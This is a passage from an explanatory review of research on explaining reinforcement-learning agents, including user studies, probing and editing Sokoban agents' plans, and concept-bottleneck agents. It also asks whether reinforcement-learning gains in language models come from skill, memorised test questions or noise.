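Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents whose average scores were almost equal. One was normal, and the other couldn't see its own ship. They showed 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning a video of each agent and asked which one was faulty. Each person then studied 20 counterfactual scenes, chosen by a fixed rule, and answered again. Half the group saw scenes generated by the researchers' network, and half saw the closest recorded frames.

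Among those who saw the drawn scenes, the share who picked the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%. None of them had identified the exact fault from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the scenes. In the group with recorded frames, the share who picked correctly fell from 63% to 47%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance in a group of 30.

The drawn scenes helped a lot even though they rarely changed the agent's action. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because the drawing network left alone whatever the agent ignored. The ship therefore never moved in the faulty agent's scenes, and people could notice this even if the rest of the scene was wrong. The scenes may not be as helpful for faults subtler than a missing object.

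Huber and colleagues therefore set a harder task. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked 81 people which objects mattered most to each agent. People who saw only ordinary scenes from the agents' play averaged 0.8 correct answers out of 3. Those who also saw Olson's counterfactuals averaged 1.18, and those who saw the newer ones averaged 1.65. But neither counterfactual group was better than the group with only ordinary scenes at choosing the right agent for a given job, such as surviving for as long as possible. People who saw Olson's counterfactuals were also less satisfied than people who saw no counterfactuals.

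Towers, Du and colleagues (October 2025) compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. For each kind of explanation, each of 100 participants answered four questions about which of these goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%. Participants also rated how easy the task felt and how well they understood, on scales from 1 to 5.

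| Explanation | Correct answers | Felt ease | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video worked for all four goals. The reward forecasts worked mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise because its expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecasts was close to guessing.

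How easy an explanation felt was a poor guide to how well it worked. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, though they answered about half as many questions correctly with it. When they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. Developers who ask users whether an explanation helped may pick the wrong one.

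Some of the low scores may be due to the survey rather than the tools. Several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. A single saliency map also gives little information about a long-term goal, even if it accurately shows what affected the next move.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, gave 70 people a more practical problem. An agent had to make coffee from a made-up recipe in a simulated kitchen, but someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to do the right thing. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what happened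 to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both.

The pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent, but the set-up was favourable. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent on a fixed layout, so a picture of the scene it expected was close to a picture of the kitchen before someone tampered with it. An agent trained on many kitchens would have no single expected layout to show.

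### From a suggestion to a finding

An explanation is useful if it narrows a long list of possible causes to a few worth testing. It can't show which one is the real cause, because policies that work differently can produce the same map, clip or sentence. In the maze, an agent that watched the door would have produced the same blurring maps as one that watched the guard. To find out whether the door or the guard affects the agent's actions, someone has to change one and leave the other alone.

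For the agents in this section, the tests could look like this:

| What the explanation suggests | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The pinball agent doesn't need the flippers | Disconnect the flipper buttons | The score stays the same |
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Move the tunnel and record where the ball goes | The agent sends the ball to the new place |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score | Change the display | The reward changes, as Atrey and colleagues found |
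| The faulty Space Invaders agent can't see its ship | Move the ship and leave everything else alone | The agent's choice of action stays the same |

All four tests change the game, so none of them meets the causation standard, which requires changing the network's internal activity while the picture stays the same.

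## Can a concept be found inside the agent's network?

Researchers have to look inside the network to test the causation standard. One of their most detailed cases is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using *probing*, which tests whether a network encodes a concept, they found that the agent's network encodes the routes along which it will push the boxes. They also used *intervention*, which alters the encoding, and found that editing the routes changes where the boxes go.

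### How probing works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Pong network encodes if the ball is above, below or level with the agent's paddle:

1. Let the trained agent play. For each frame, save the network's internal activity, a list of numbers g, and label the frame "above", "below" or "level".
2. Train a simple classifier, the *probe*, to predict the label from g. The agent's network stays frozen.
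3. Test the probe on frames from new episodes.
4. Train similar probes on other inputs as controls, and compare.

A linear probe learns a list of weights wₖ for each label k and calculates

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

which means multiplying each number in g by its weight and adding up the results. It predicts the label with the highest score. The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful classifier could work out the ball's position by itself from any activity that still contains the picture.

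The controls in step 4 guard against the same mistake. The researcher trains one probe on the raw picture and another on an untrained network, since even random weights preserve much of the picture's information. The researcher also calculates the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Only accuracy above all three baselines is evidence that training produced the encoding.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied probes to a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The probes could still predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. Many of these concepts became readable at around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. The study also analyzed AlphaZero's games, but these two methods can't show whether the network used the concepts to choose its moves.

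### Reading a Sokoban agent's plan

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board with walls. It can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solved 97.3% of unfamiliar levels. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, so it might have learned to plan or just learned good rules of thumb.

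The researchers probed for two concepts on every square of the board:

- **Box push direction:** which way the agent will next push a box off this square (up, down, left, right or never).
- **Agent approach direction:** which way the agent will be moving when it next steps onto this square, with the same five labels.

Both concepts concern the future, so the researchers could label an episode's frames only after it ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and the smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers for the square in question.

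Accuracy would be misleading here because the agent never pushes a box off about 90% of squares. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which is high for a label only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and rarely assigns it to others. This table gives the average F1 over the five labels for the network's second layer, where 1 is perfect.

| | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3×3 squares | Raw board, 3×3 squares |
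|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the probe's input doubles its score on the raw board but barely changes its score on the network. The network therefore stores the prediction for each square at that square.

The researchers used the same method to reject another hypothesis, that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Even when probes received a whole layer of the network as input, they predicted the agent's move a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

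The decoded routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, improving over the 15 updates its network made in that time. In individual examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met.

### Changing the plan

A probe's weights also provide a way to edit the network. To make it encode label k at a square, the researchers add that label's weights to the activity there:

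g′ = g + wₖ

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and took the short one without intervention. At every step, they added the weights for "never" along the short path. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long path until the agent stepped there. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long path. In other levels, they tried to make the agent move a box along a longer route. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they repeated everything with random weights of similar size.

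| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box goes the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights worked much better than random ones, but random weights sometimes worked too. In the third layer, the five sets of random weights had an average success rate of 27.8% for the agent's path, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since success rates can't be negative, at least one random set must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Some disturbances can apparently push the agent off the short path without encoding the intended plan.

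Another set of 200 levels makes this explanation less plausible. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. The agent normally pushes the first box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor, and it fails all 200 levels. With extra time to plan, it solves most of them. Encoding a step into the corridor also let the agent solve levels without the extra time, and this worked well in the second layer. Encoding a different push for the first box did no better than random weights in the second layer, though it worked in the third.

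The agent therefore meets the causation standard for these two concepts, at least in the levels tried. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones disrupted the agent's play, probably by creating network activity that never occurs in normal games.

### Finding the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined another Sokoban agent of the same design and found that much of its plan could be read directly. Each of the agent's three layers contains 32 maps of the board, called *channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as parts of the plan.

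Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 cut it by only 10.5%. The number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut success by 41.3%.

The team also compared editing the channels with editing along a probe's weights, testing across 10,000 moves whether each could make the agent choose a different next action. For box movements, channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The team concludes that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results support that conclusion much better for the agent's movements than for the boxes', where the gap between the two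 methods is about as large as the uncertainty. The scores for the agent's movements are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The connections between the channels supported the earlier impression that routes grow from both ends. Some connections extend a route forward from a box, others extend it backward from a target, and negative values at walls cut off routes that can't work. The researchers then used this explanation to change the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

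### Readable but unused

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether agents act on the concepts they encode, using small tasks in which the relevant concept is known exactly. In one task, a string of 0s and 1s grows one digit at a time. The agent chooses about half the digits, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the string ends in 101. To play well, it must track how much of the pattern is already in place.

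Probes could read this progress from the trained networks, though the agents played well below the best possible level. Allchin edited the encoded progress in five training runs and checked whether the agent switched to the correct action for the new state. It did so in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Three of the five runs were above the random level.

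Editing a concept inside the network can test whether the agent uses it, but a failed edit doesn't prove that the concept is unused. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes trained with and without a penalty on large weights. The probes without a penalty predicted best, but editing along their weights did almost nothing. With a well-chosen penalty, the prediction error was more than ten times larger by the paper's measure, but most edits had the expected effect. The most accurate probe may therefore give the wrong direction for an edit. In Allchin's two unresponsive runs, the agents may not have used the encoded progress, or the edits may have missed the part of the encoding they used.

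The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for editing it. In a nine-layer Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues could read the planned box routes slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but editing those routes worked much better in layer 6. They suggest that several layers represent the plan and only one revises it.

### Used but missed by the probe

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that researchers who try only linear methods can't rule out stronger results from non-linear ones. A negative result is therefore more convincing if a non-linear probe also fails.

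Allchin ran this check on 153 randomly generated tasks, with five training runs for each. A task counted as a failure if the linear probe, averaged over the runs, achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. Of the 153 tasks, 106 failed, and 103 of those still failed when Allchin used a small neural network as the probe. Networks of the same design could represent the state when trained directly on the correct answers, so the failures weren't due to a lack of capacity.

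Agents in these tasks rarely earned high reward without learning the concept. Only 2 of the 106 failures came with at least 85% of the best achievable reward, though the tasks had at most seven states, far fewer than a video game has. Low reward was not a clear sign of whether an agent had learned the concept. In one task, where the string had to end in 1000, the agents encoded the state well but reached only 41% of the best reward. In another, based on the check digits of product barcodes, the reward was also far below the best possible, but the probe found almost no trace of the state.

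### Do the findings repeat across training runs?

The small error ranges in the main Sokoban experiments come from training five *probes* on one agent. They measure how closely the probes agree and don't indicate whether another training run would produce an agent that plans. Bush and colleagues found both concepts in three agents with different network designs and intervened successfully in all three. However, they trained only one agent per design, and two of the three needed edits four times as strong.

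Taufeeque and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They analysed one agent in depth, then found the same kinds of channels and connections in four others from separate training runs.

Allchin's results repeat less reliably, and the amount of variation depends on the task. In one family of tasks, the agent has to track the remainder when a binary number is divided by k. Over five runs, the probe beat guessing by 36 ± 3 percentage points for k = 3 and by 24 ± 16 points for k = 5 (95% intervals). Rewards also varied much more for k = 5, so runs that differ in what they encode may have learned different amounts. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments with PPO that how closely the internal encodings of two runs agree can depend on which policies the runs reached.

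Researchers should therefore repeat both the probing and the intervention on several training runs. In the 101 task, repeating only the probing would not have shown that some runs responded to edits and others didn't.

### Who chooses the concepts?

A probe can find only concepts the researcher has labelled. When Bush and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Pac-Man, they first looked for the concept "agent approach direction" and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would leave within the next 16 steps. This short horizon may suit a game with moving ghosts, where distant plans soon go out of date. But trying several concepts and keeping the one that works increases the risk of a chance finding, so the result needs to be tested again.

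Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, measured how much this choice matters. They gave a team of AI agents the trained network from the original Sokoban study, which Chung also worked on, and asked whether it planned, without telling them the answer or allowing web access. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of that study's 11 findings. It did better on probing than on intervention and missed that routes grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on.

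The Sokoban paper had been public for about a year when the underlying language models came out, so it may have been in their training data. That alone can't explain the successful team's result, though, because the weaker systems used the same models.

Letting an algorithm propose the concepts can reduce the dependence on human guesses. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels and kept only those it could teach to another AI agent. Four leading grandmasters then studied chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The researchers still decided what form a concept could take, since they searched only for directions in the network's activity that involve few of its activation values.

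### Agents that must act through named concepts

*Concept-bottleneck agents* avoid the search for hidden concepts because their design forces them to choose actions from a list of named ones. In the version described in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a network predicts the concepts and then uses only those predictions to act. Training minimises

total loss = reward loss + λ × concept loss

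The concept loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and λ sets its weight relative to earning reward. A person can intervene by overwriting a prediction, for example by changing "ball above paddle" to "ball below paddle".

The SCoBots that revealed the Pong shortcut calculate their concepts with fixed formulas instead of predicting them. A small neural network learns to play from these concepts, and an algorithm then converts the network into the decision tree.

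Even with this restriction, Delfosse and colleagues found that SCoBots scored at least about as well as ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games, with three training runs each, and slightly better on five of them. But the researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant and had added rewards in some games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

A person can correct such an agent by deleting a concept and retraining the agent, as the researchers did with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Concepts can also be used to define new rewards. In Kangaroo, the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the captured joey, and the agents then completed the level. Deep agents and SCoBots without this reward scored fairly well but never completed the level.

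The main drawback is that someone has to supply suitable concepts. When the researchers removed the relations and left only the objects' basic properties, the decision trees did worse on six of the nine games. The object lists were also nearly error-free because they came from the game's memory. In a test with simulated errors, where 5% of objects went undetected and positions were typically off by a few pixels, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. Mazes are harder to represent, because a list of objects doesn't describe which paths are open.

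Bottlenecks that learn to predict their concepts can also *leak*. If a network outputs a 0.71 probability that the ball is above the paddle in some frames and 0.73 in others, the small difference could carry information about the opponent. The agent would then appear to act on the ball's position while still using the shortcut. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, raises leakage as an open question and describes studies with people as the most pressing need. In the Pong and Kangaroo examples, the researchers who had built the agents also corrected them.

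## When reinforcement learning raises a language model's score, is it skill, memory or noise?

An Atari agent usually starts with random weights, so any skill it has afterwards came from training. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. If its score on a mathematics test then rises, it may have become better at mathematics, but it may also be making better use of an ability it already had or recalling answers from that text. The score may also have risen by chance.

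### Learning from checkable answers

For mathematics and code, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual procedure, called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question. The program compares each one with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets the weight

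Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. As in the policy-gradient update described earlier, a positive weight makes an answer more probable and a negative weight makes it less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. As with agent A's jackpots, the one success counts as much as the seven failures together, and the update also strengthens any faulty reasoning that led to the correct answer. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

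For a language model, an episode is one written answer, its return is 0 or 1, and each question is a task. Every training run starts from the same pretrained model, so all runs share the same initial knowledge. The training seed determines, among other things, which answers the model samples while it learns, and a separate evaluation seed determines which answers it samples when tested after training.

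### Thirty questions and a lot of noise

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small models with 20 evaluation seeds each. One of their tests was AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 points. The paper gives the standard deviation between evaluations as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 9.1 points (the square root of 0.25/30). No standard deviation in the paper's main results exceeds 9.0.

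Even 5 points is enough to hide a typical improvement or be mistaken for one. The researchers re-tested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. This table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten evaluations.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
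| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They concluded that most of the gains fell within the spread of the starting model's scores, and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across their tests.

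This comparison is a little too strict, because an average of ten evaluations varies less than a single evaluation does. STILL-3 leads the starting model by 6.0 points on AIME 2024, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points. The lead is probably real for those 30 questions, although one evaluation of each model could easily have missed it. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, less than its standard error.

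The study also tested the effects of sampling settings, hardware, software and prompt format, but it didn't repeat any training. Each model in the table came from one training run, so the results can't show whether repeating the training would produce another DeepScaleR or another Open-RS1.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how noise from training and noise from testing each affect the list of questions a model rarely answers correctly. They trained a very small model five times and listed the questions that each trained model answered correctly at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per question, the lists from two training runs had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. But two lists made by testing the *same* trained model twice had an overlap of only 0.798. About 81% of the apparent disagreement between training runs (0.202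 of 0.249) therefore appeared without any difference in training. By contrast, Sahu and Pandey's website agent had identical scores on repeated tests but large differences between training runs. A team can't know which kind of noise is larger without measuring both.

### Random rewards that raised the score

Noise is easier to rule out on a larger test. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems, so random variation in the answers can't produce a standard deviation of more than about 2.2 points. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got large gains on this test even from rewards that contained no useful information. They used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model that initially scored 49.4%.

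| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin-toss model's new score of about 71% is not enough on its own to show that it learned mathematics from its rewards. The same rewards barely improved models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. The gains were also much smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

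A model can learn from rewards assigned by coin toss, even though the rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), typically to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability leaves that range, clipping blocks updates that would move it further out but still allows updates that move it back.

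For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping has the same effect on both sides. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the token never reaches the upper limit, and only the lower limit has an effect, which is to pull the probability back up. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, and runs with different seeds got better or worse by chance.

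*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It argues that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reward. Both explanations depend on the model already favouring the right answers, and neither explains whether it did so because of mathematical ability or because it had seen the questions before.

### Had the model seen the test?

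*Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. A model that had never seen the question could only guess the ending. Given even less of one question, the first 40% ("For how many positive integers n > 1 is"), a general Qwen2.5 model reproduced the rest word for word and then answered it correctly.

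| Share of questions completed word for word from the first 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that it had seen much of MATH-500. Memorization may also help explain a result from Hochlehnert and colleagues, in which a reinforcement learning method called Oat-Zero raised the same model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 28.0%, but on AIME 2025 only from 8.7% to 8.8%.

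Having seen the questions doesn't prove that memory caused the gains from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues needed problems that couldn't have been in the training data. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic expressions taking between 1 and 20 steps to work out. The expressions use whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

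Many of the answers have long decimals, so the model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns 0.798 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. The researchers attributed the gains to the model learning the answer format. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The team had also repeated Shao and colleagues' MATH-500 experiment, confirmed that random rewards raised the Qwen score, and concluded that contamination was the main reason.

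The arithmetic experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't isolate contamination, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than whether their problems were in the model's training data. MATH-500 has word problems where choosing a good method helps, while RandomCalculation mostly requires precise calculation. Random rewards might bring out a useful method on the first test but not on the second. The partial credit also changed how training worked. A cleaner comparison would use new problems like those in MATH-500.

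### Turning the memory off

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on misleading rewards, and treated MATH-500 questions as leaked if only the trained version answered them correctly.

The trained version scored 98% on this group. When the researchers restored the original weights in only one component of layers 18 to 20, the score fell to 86%. The same change left the score on questions from LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated test, at 70%. Scaling the activity of a few selected neurons in layer 18 up or down also moved scores on contaminated tests by about 4 points in the expected direction, but had no consistent effect on the uncontaminated test.

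These are the kind of interventions the causation standard requires, and they show that the layers matter more for questions from the contaminated test. They are weaker evidence that the model was recalling answers. The researchers chose the "leaked" questions because the original model got them wrong, but it scored 78% on them when tested again. Many of its first failures may therefore have been bad luck or formatting errors, which training could correct without the model recalling any answers. The "leaked" questions may also include some that the model learned to solve.

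Yan and colleagues also found improvements that contamination doesn't explain. Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly after training, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training taught the model to format its answers properly and brought out abilities it already had. They also found the memory mechanism in a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but limit the claim to that family because they saw no comparable pattern in Llama or OLMo.

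### Abilities that were already there

Shao and colleagues had proposed that one such ability was reasoning in code. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. About 61% of its answers with code were correct, compared with roughly a third of those without. Every kind of reward in the experiment raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more, at least at first. With correct rewards, the share later fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

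The researchers tested this explanation by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training. The same sentence lowered the scores of both Llama models they tried, which had no useful habit of solving problems with code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still answer familiar questions after the researchers changed the numbers, which is evidence against the simplest memory explanation because a memorised answer would then be wrong. But when they reworded the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code, so the habit seems to depend on familiar wording.

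If a single sentence can add 15 points, the starting score was too low a baseline. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page about the same project, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Wu and colleagues found that leaving out the model's standard chat format also helped a lot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting methods, such as showing the model a few worked examples, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

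A related training method also produced a gain that depended little on correct answers. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves that could see the solution. In one setting, where the copy reasoned at length and the model being trained did not, the average score rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When the researchers hid the solution from the copy, the score still reached 55.4%, so most of the small gain came from picking up the copy's style of reasoning.

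### Random rewards without leaked answers

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination is only part of the explanation. The researchers took several released versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its training, and trained each one with either correct or random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
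|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early in *mid-training*, a later stage with more task-focused text | (a gain) | 26.8 points |

The model can't have memorised answers to problems created after it was trained, so these results rule out leaked answers. But it may still have seen many problems of the same type, especially in the task-focused text, and that familiarity could have raised its score.

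In another experiment, the training questions were strings of random tokens. When these came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction contained no answers, so it must have prompted behaviour the model already had, which training could then strengthen.

However, the gains from random rewards depend heavily on a few lucky runs. The mean gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs that all started at 13.5%. Four of them finished between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have finished at an average of between 8% and 17%, about where they began. Across twelve mid-training versions of OLMo-2, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Random rewards can therefore bring out an ability, but a team that tried them once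 would often see no gain.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, for example if the model learns to more reliably produce answers it could already find. They also don't dispute that Qwen had seen MATH-500. The two explanations apply to different cases and can both be true of one model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a higher MATH-500 score is poor evidence of new skill, and nobody has measured how much of the rise came from memory. For the OLMo-2 versions, leaked answers can't explain the gains on generated problems.

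The table also contains good evidence that OLMo-2 learned from correct rewards. At the end of pretraining, it solved 2.5% of the generated problems. After training with correct rewards, its four runs finished between 61.5% and 90.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points on average. Noise and leaked answers can't account for a difference that large, so the information in the rewards must have mattered. It is harder to tell from a score whether the model acquired a new skill or learned to combine skills it already had.

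### Problems with no published answer

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many used only the Qwen2.5 family, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers had not been published. World experts took the problems from their own notes or created them by changing the conditions of a calculation in one of their papers. A typical problem would take such an expert about a day or less.

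| Problems solved out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Memorised answers can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and in several cases Astra's answer differed from the expert's. Each time, the experts rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra had been right. A model that had memorised the original solutions would have repeated those errors.

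Memory still helps by supplying methods and formulas. The agents did almost as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialised papers, so they must have remembered much of the literature. But recalling a formula is different from using it properly. One problem asks for the four-dimensional equivalent of a published five-dimensional calculation. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong, while Astra adapted them.

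Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition, so small differences mean little. With web search, Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more. If the two were equally good, all three problems on which they differed would favour the same agent a quarter of the time. GLM did better without web search largely because, with web search, it made one sign error that spread through a set of linked problems. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a few answers may have reached an AI company's servers, but that seems unlikely to explain 49 correct answers.

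The scores show that these agents have the skill, but not how much of it came from reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require testing the same model before and after training, but the study tested only finished agents.

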